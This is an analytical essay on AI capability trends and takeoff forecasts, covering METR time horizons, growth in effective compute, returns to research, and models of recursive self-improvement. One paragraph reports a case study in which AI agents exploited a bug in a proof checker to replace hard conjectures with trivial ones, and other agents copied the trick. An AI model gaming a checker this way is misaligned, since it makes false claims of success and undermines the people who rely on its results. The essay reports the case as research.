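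Thorstad's objection that research gets harder applies here too. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, at about the same cost. That would offset the fall in productivity in Thorstad's chip example. The reply is strong where thinking limits progress, but adding researchers doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

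Measuring improvement is a harder obstacle. The process needs a quick, reliable way to tell whether a new system is better, and nobody has designed a practical test of general ability that works far above the human level. A flawed test could steer the process in the wrong direction. In one case study in the paper, a group of AI agents worked on proving mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues take these objections as a sign that AI could help to monitor AI, provided the agents had some way to punish cheating or call in a person. The objectors had neither, so the study offers only limited evidence that this would work.

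Governments or developers could also choose to slow progress along any of these routes, for instance after a serious accident, but competition between companies and countries would pressure them not to.

Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that AI would stop exactly at the human level, because several obstacles would all have to be insurmountable. With low confidence, they expect progress either to stall before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly into weak ASI. They say the possibility of ASI within a decade or two is hard to dismiss. Their argument against a stop at the human level is persuasive for obstacles unrelated to human ability, such as electricity supply. It is weaker for the abstraction barrier, as they partly concede, because a model limited to human concepts might well level off near the human level. People might also choose to stop there.

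### Where System C falls

System A, the program that is superhuman in one field, is too narrow to count, although it might pass the thought experiment in that field. For example, AlphaGo would probably beat a team of Go experts using 2010 software, however long the team prepared.

System B, a leading general model of late 2026, is far from the threshold. The human group has ten years to work on its problem, and System B is weakest at long projects. It can finish some work much sooner than a large team could, but an ASI would have to outperform the group across nearly all human activity.

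System C, the million fast human-level copies, is the hard case. It would do ten million person-years of work a year, so it would need only about eleven days to match the 300,000 person-years of a 30,000-member group. If only the amount of work mattered, System C would easily meet the definition.

But extra copies add little to work that can't be divided. If the experts needed all ten years because each discovery depended on the one before, System C would still need a year, even if its copies were as good as the experts. It would need longer if the work involved slow experiments. On problems like these, System C might reach the same result sooner, but not a better one.

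The ability of each copy matters even more, as it does under Bostrom's definition. Copies with a median adult's ability would probably start without research expertise, but they could learn. One copy could study a speciality for a year, or ten years of its own time, and developers could then duplicate it. The result could be a leading physicist or only a well-read amateur, depending on how well the AI learns, which "median human-level" doesn't specify.

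Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems amounted to ASI if each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person. System C is at the bottom of that range in both numbers and speed. The researchers also leave open whether groups of AIs could handle most research or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

The answer affects how soon ASI could follow AGI. System C does as much work as ten million copies running at human speed. Starting from 1,000 copies, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would reach that number in four years. If System C counts as ASI, that growth could be enough, even if no individual model improved. If it doesn't count because its copies lack some ability the experts have, running more copies wouldn't add that ability, and developers would have to build a better model.

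## Measured trends in AI: what is growing exponentially and what is not

Some charts of AI progress track inputs such as chips and money, others track test results, and a few track what people get done with AI. Inputs have the longest and steadiest record of exponential growth. The record for test results is shorter and depends a good deal on which tests are used. The record for real work is the shortest and shows less progress.

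### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Genewein and colleagues get their figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three growth rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | Length of record | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: computation per dollar | 1.5× | Six decades | Probably the least uncertain of the three |
| Money spent on hardware | 2.5× | About a decade | Whether investors can keep it up |
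| Algorithms: less computation for the same result | 3× | About a decade | Some estimates are as high as 6× |

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which fits the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. Including algorithms raises the product to 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers pick a level of performance and work out how much less computation a newer method needs to reach it. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Studies of language models found similar or faster gains, but over a shorter period. Matching an old result with less computation is different from achieving a new one, so treating efficiency gains as equivalent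 to extra chips is partly a convention.

Small differences in these factors become very large over a decade, even though growth is exponential in all three of the following cases. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion in ten years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the yearly rate is 22.5 and the ten-year factor is about 33 trillion. If spending stops growing but the other two factors continue, the yearly rate is 4.5 and the ten-year factor is about 3.4 million. The past growth is well documented, but the ten-billion figure is only an illustration.

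### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known measure of ability that seems to grow exponentially is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an estimate.
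2. An AI agent, which is a model plus software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times. A program scores most attempts automatically, and people check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

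where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *b* is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method as an application of item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, with human time as the guide to how hard each question is.

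A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human is also assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Each task must be one coherent piece of work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

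### One series, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table gives some of those results, followed by the result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
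| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

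(In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%.)

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times in 32 months, or once every five months. Fitting a line through all the leading models gives a different doubling time depending on where the line starts.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
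| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

A steady exponential would give roughly the same doubling time from any starting year. The measured doubling times differ, so either progress sped up or a few models are distorting the later trends. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports confidence intervals of 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days for the first two figures. These do not quite overlap, which favours a real acceleration, although the two trends share most of their recent data. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure, which rests on the fewest models and deserves the least confidence.

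For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But this comparison ended before most of the period of faster growth, so it is weak evidence against faster-than-exponential growth since then. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, any estimate of the ceiling would be a guess.

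The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, it was 109 days with the old task suite and 89 days with the new one. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Uncertainty about the human times affects the trend less than it affects the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the time between doublings wouldn't change. The trend would be wrong if the error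 grew with task length, for instance because METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR. Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's data up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so a few more months of data changed little.

On this measure, ability has roughly kept pace with the inputs. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the horizon has grown between 3.6-fold and 17-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons (plausible range 31% to 71%) and extra computation for the rest. The factors that Genewein and colleagues multiply give almost the same split, because the threefold gain from algorithms makes up 45% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

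### Higher success rates and the 16-hour ceiling

A tool that fails half the time is often useless, or at least needs all its work checked. Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap. Suppose an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, halving each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth. A constant risk per minute therefore cannot explain all of GPT-5's failures, and it must also have failed at some fairly short tasks for other reasons. METR's detailed results fit this.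 Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never at another third, and sometimes at the rest.

GPT-5's two figures correspond to a *b* of about 0.8 in the formula. The same curve would put its 90% horizon at about nine minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so using the 80% standard moves forecast dates later while barely changing the growth rate.

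METR has run short of hard tasks and now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and its suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People have completed timed attempts at only five of these, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and the series can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2026.

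Some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to an assessment METR released on 20 November 2026, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article about the assessment. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

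This difference is expected given how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, works best when a program can check the answer, as it could for all of METR's older tasks. The exponential trend may describe checkable work much better than it describes choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

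### The same progress on different scales

Progress looks much less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best model's score has risen roughly linearly, by about the same number of points each year.

The two measures are nonetheless compatible. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, the index should rise by about 15 points a year. As with Elo ratings, each additional point on the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by a fixed factor.

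The table follows one imaginary series of models that improves at this rate, starting with an index of 100 and a 50% horizon of one hour. The table uses GPT-5's curve to calculate the chance of completing an eight-hour task.

| Year | Capability index | 50% time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour | 16% |
| 1 | 115 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 130 | 64 hours | 84% |
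| 3 | 145 | 512 hours | 97% |

For the same models, the index grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, and the success rate follows an S-curve. The success rate barely rises in year 3 because the test has become too easy to measure further progress, so someone looking only at the last column might wrongly conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

Ability has no natural unit, so no column shows the real rate of progress. Human time is a familiar unit, but going from three minutes to thirty isn't necessarily the same size of improvement as going from thirty minutes to five hours. A three-minute task may need one piece of knowledge, while a five-hour task may need a plan and the ability to notice that the plan has failed. The best measure depends on what someone wants to predict. The horizon is more useful to an employer deciding which jobs to hand over to AI, while a steady index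 is better for noticing a change of pace.

One such change appears in Anthropic's own index of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Its main result, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If points on the index correspond to doublings, the doubling time has shortened and growth has been faster than exponential, at least for a year.

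One reason for caution about the acceleration is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also notes that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is. How much of the acceleration came from AI doing research is a separate question.

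### What happens in real work

AI tests tend to use tidy problems. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result, not just whether it passed an automatic check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code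 that serves models to users.

Since agents completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own work was probably around two or three hours in October. Another company's model had already reached at least 16 hours on METR's benchmark in the spring. The gap is much wider at 80% success. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

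Part of this gap comes from differences between the people being compared. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may do in ten minutes what would take METR's newcomer an hour. Naam acknowledges this and says forecasters expected a gap of up to tenfold, which would still leave a good deal unexplained. He argues convincingly that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do at work.

The evidence is more mixed for his claim that real ability is growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted. He notes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on tasks longer than four hours. Agents may be quickly learning to do long tasks some of the time, while they still fail a minority of short tasks, which keeps their reliability down.

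Success rates, the share of companies that use AI, and the share of a job that AI can do cannot exceed 100%, so they can't keep doubling. Spending on AI has no such limit. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. That figure measures how much researchers use agents and is weak evidence of what they accomplish with them.

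METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers fields outside software, such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI can therefore remain much better at some tasks than others even if every horizon doubles at the same rate. For example, a one-minute horizon is almost ten doublings behind a 16-hour horizon, which is a gap of more than three years if each doubling takes four months.

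### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, a factor of 125, takes about seven doublings, since 2⁷ is 128. If we count from May 2026, when METR published its 16-hour ceiling, the date when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date reached |
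|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 20 months | Early 2028 |
| Four months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 196 days | About 3.7 years | Early 2030 |

An error in the starting point changes the dates less than the choice of doubling time, which moves them by two years. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, each date is one doubling earlier, which is between three and six and a half months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the dates later. If the 80% horizon stays between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it reaches a working year about two and a half doublings later, or ten months at the middle rate.

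In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the more modest prediction that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real software work. A month of work is less than four doublings from 16 hours, so even the slowest of the three rates would get there by the spring of 2028. The weak part of the prediction is still the assumption that the results carry over to real work.

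Nobody could check a year-long horizon the way METR checked shorter ones. Timing one professional on each of 30 year-long tasks would take 30 person-years, and some of the professionals would fail or resign. METR would have to rely almost entirely on estimated task lengths, as it already does for most tasks of eight hours or more.

If a model reached a 2,000-hour horizon and everyone accepted the measurement, it could complete, half the time, a self-contained software project that takes one skilled newcomer a year. That would make it an extraordinary tool, and the ability is a plausible part of many definitions of AGI. It wouldn't establish ASI, because the model might have a much shorter horizon in medicine or diplomacy. Even within software, matching one competent professional half the time falls far short of Good's standard, let alone that of Genewein and colleagues.

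METR's unit is an indivisible piece of work for one person, so the scale doesn't fit the 300,000 person-years of work that Genewein and colleagues' experts might put in. Continuing the line that far would take about 18 more doublings, or another six years at four months each, but no single person could do a 300,000-year task. The scale also excludes problems that people can't solve at all, because they have no human completion time. Those problems are a large part of what people hope a superintelligence would solve.

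On this scale, System C's million copies would score no higher than a single copy unless together they could complete a task too long for any one copy.

### Whether the inputs will slow down

All these dates assume that the trend continues, and the most obvious threat to it is cost. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year becomes about 9,500 times larger in a decade. A developer that spent $10 billion on hardware this year would by then be spending $95 trillion a year, which is most of what the world now produces annually. Spending growth therefore has to slow at some point, though when is an open question.

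Electricity is a related limit. If the energy efficiency of chips improved 1.5-fold a year, the same rate as computation per dollar, the power that new hardware needs would still grow 2.5-fold a year along with spending. After five years it would have grown nearly a hundredfold. A one-gigawatt data centre would grow to nearly a hundred gigawatts, around a fifth of average American electricity use. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, even when there is enough money.

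If spending stopped growing today, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. If horizons follow effective compute, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six and a half months, and a year-long horizon would arrive in early 2030 instead of September 2028. Progress would probably be slower than this, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so flat spending would slow that work too.

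Part of the recent pace may also have been a one-off. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small share of developers' computing budgets. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets fifty times as much computation without any growth in the budget. After that, raising the share can at most double that computation, and further growth requires a bigger budget. This is a good reason not to rely on the 89-day doubling time, but it doesn't cast doubt on the longer trend, which began well before the share rose.

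Diminishing returns could slow progress even if the inputs keep growing. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, the formulas that relate computing power to performance, have predicted results well over limited ranges, but usually show an eventual plateau and sometimes break down. A plateau on one benchmark may only mean that models already score near its maximum, as in the table of scales. A slower yearly rise in the ECI would be better evidence of a slowdown, because the ECI can draw on new and harder benchmarks.

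The main reply to the argument from cost is that AI would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of using models at a fixed level of performance has recently fallen even faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year, partly because of competition. Today's abilities could therefore spread widely after the most capable models stopped improving, which would be a large economic change even without ASI.

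There is also some evidence that the limits are not close. Infobae reports that METR, after its work inside Anthropic, saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would become a major obstacle in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI assistance has already made research about twice as fast, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as strict a limit as some economists have claimed. He accepts that a shortage could still limit progress later, which he thinks was always the more plausible concern.

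The experts who expect growth are hardly more certain about the longer term. Genewein and colleagues think the inputs might grow without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They also say the current approach may just as well reach its natural limits by then. If the benchmark kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working year before either outcome was clear.

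## AI that speeds up AI research: when improvement would be exponential, faster or slower

Nearly all the growth described so far happened while companies were adding researchers and chips every year. If AI systems take over the research, software might keep improving without those additions, and might improve faster and faster. Better software does more research, as Good assumed, but each further improvement also takes more effort to find, as Thorstad objected. Economists study which effect is larger using an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth.

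### The growth equation

"Software" here means everything except the chips, so it includes training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. Call its level *A*, and measure it by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. Then

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*R* is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, progress is only 41% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

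The progress of a fixed-size team therefore slows in percentage terms. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 24 and the third 48, because the team adds the same amount every year, which is linear growth.

Companies have avoided this slowdown by increasing the effort. When effort grows by a constant percentage, software settles into exponential growth at the rate where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

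growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *R*

The ratio λ/β is called *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. If research effort doubles every year, software doubles every 10 months when *r* is 1.2 and every 17 months when *r* is 0.7. Software grows at a steady exponential rate in both cases, so a long record of exponential progress doesn't show whether *r* is above or below 1 unless we also know how fast effort was growing.

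Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast research effort and software efficiency have grown. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three a year. They assume that effort and software efficiency both tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1.

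### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI systems now do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of copies the chips can run, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. (The hardware behind System C, for example, would run two million fast copies instead of one million.) The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as the software improves, and growth is hyperbolic. If *r* equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls.

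Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in six weeks. If every later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Between these cases, if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

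The next table uses the equation with β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Total time for ten | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings multiply the software level by about a thousand. In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to less than eight years no matter how many there are, and the formula then reaches infinity.

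Only the middle column, where *r* is exactly 1, shows exponential growth, so the claim that AI will improve exponentially because it will improve itself describes a special case. Forethought suggests that progress could stay close to exponential if people restricted AI whenever it seemed to be improving too fast and loosened the restrictions whenever it seemed to be improving too slowly, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Growth could also stay exponential because companies kept adding chips, but then self-improvement would be only part of the cause.

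Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because companies could run so many artificial researchers at once. If the first doubling took one month, an *r* of 0.7 would still bring about a thirtyfold improvement within a year. (They hold λ at 1 and let β vary, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the table.) The improvement in that first year could matter more to whether AI reaches ASI than the eventual shape of the curve.

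### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have estimated *r* by comparing how fast a field's algorithms improved with how fast the effort to improve them grew, usually measured by the number of people working on them. The figures below come from Forethought and from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range, where reported |
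|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but the ranges for chess and image recognition include 1. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort. If the average newcomer to a popular field contributes less than the people already there, effort has grown more slowly than the headcount, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

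Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures for AI research as a whole. They think that combining better training with improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But the historical gains all came while computing power was growing fast, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

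These adjustments are mostly judgement, and each is bigger than the difference between the outer columns of the table of doublings. The final range includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion. The argument that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion is still persuasive, since returns have been high enough in several fields. But *r* would have to fall eventually, approaching zero near the physical limit of what the chips can do, because more research couldn't produce further gains.

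### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to the final training of its products, and that the rest went to experiments and other development work. If a company had ten times as many artificial researchers but no more chips, each would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments.

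How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is high, a company can make up for a shortage of researchers or chips by using more of the other. When it is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

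The best-known attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but the elasticity falls to about zero in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data are thin in both cases, particularly on wages and research computing, so the result depends on the choice of model.

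Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that AI researchers could work around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A company with abundant artificial researchers could choose the most informative experiments, check each one for bugs and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

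The main argument on the other side is that software progress may have depended on growing hardware. Each increase in scale let researchers look for methods that nobody could try before, and the first discoveries at a new scale are probably the easiest. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would have no new scales to explore. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been larger for big training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm doesn't help until someone has enough computing power to use it. Cunningham and colleagues also offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers concentrated on methods for large scale because they expected to have more chips. If researchers stopped getting more chips, they might concentrate on something else.

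As Davidson argued from METR's findings at Anthropic, an elasticity of exactly zero looks hard to defend at present. But a company that saves a good deal by cutting wasteful experiments can't repeat that saving. The shortage is therefore much more likely to slow a thousandfold increase in research labour than a twofold one, and an explosion would need the larger increase.

### More copies of the same researcher

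Another weakness of the standard equation is that it treats research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, if System C's copies are only as able as a median adult, even a large number of them may not match a top researcher.

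Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same number of artificial researchers is spread over more tasks. When the number of chips and human staff is fixed, an explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and each has its own version of *r* that has to exceed 1.

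To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines the growth in METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. The estimated return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement between published estimates and the data come from past AI development.

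The capability estimate assumes that real research resembles METR's tasks, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work gives some reason to doubt this. But the estimate has considerable room for error. If the other inputs stayed the same, the capability return would fall below 1 only if horizons on real research took longer than about 15 months to double.

Efficiency progress is much closer to the threshold for an explosion. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produce one. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements inside the leading companies would do more to settle the question than further work on time horizons. Those measurements would not settle the dispute about experiments, which the model leaves out.

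### Why the curve may never become vertical

All these models treat improvement as continuous, as though each small gain in software immediately helped produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design a method, test it and often train a new model before they benefit. Ord shows that the generation time, which is how long this cycle takes, determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve reaches infinity).

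He argues from the premise that each trip round the loop adds a finite amount. If every trip takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite, however large the individual gains are. To reach infinity by some date, the system must complete infinitely many trips before it, so the generation time has to fall towards zero.

The time each generation takes also has to fall quickly enough for the curve to become vertical. Generation times of one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that period. Times of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never becomes vertical. When the times do shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and even adding the same fixed amount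 every generation would make the curve vertical.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, their speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of pretraining a model takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the slower loops did not improve.

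Eth and Davidson had also considered training time, and argue that it would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. After a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could make training three times faster and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. This is a good argument against the view that a training run must always take months, but it doesn't show that training time could fall to zero, which an asymptote requires.

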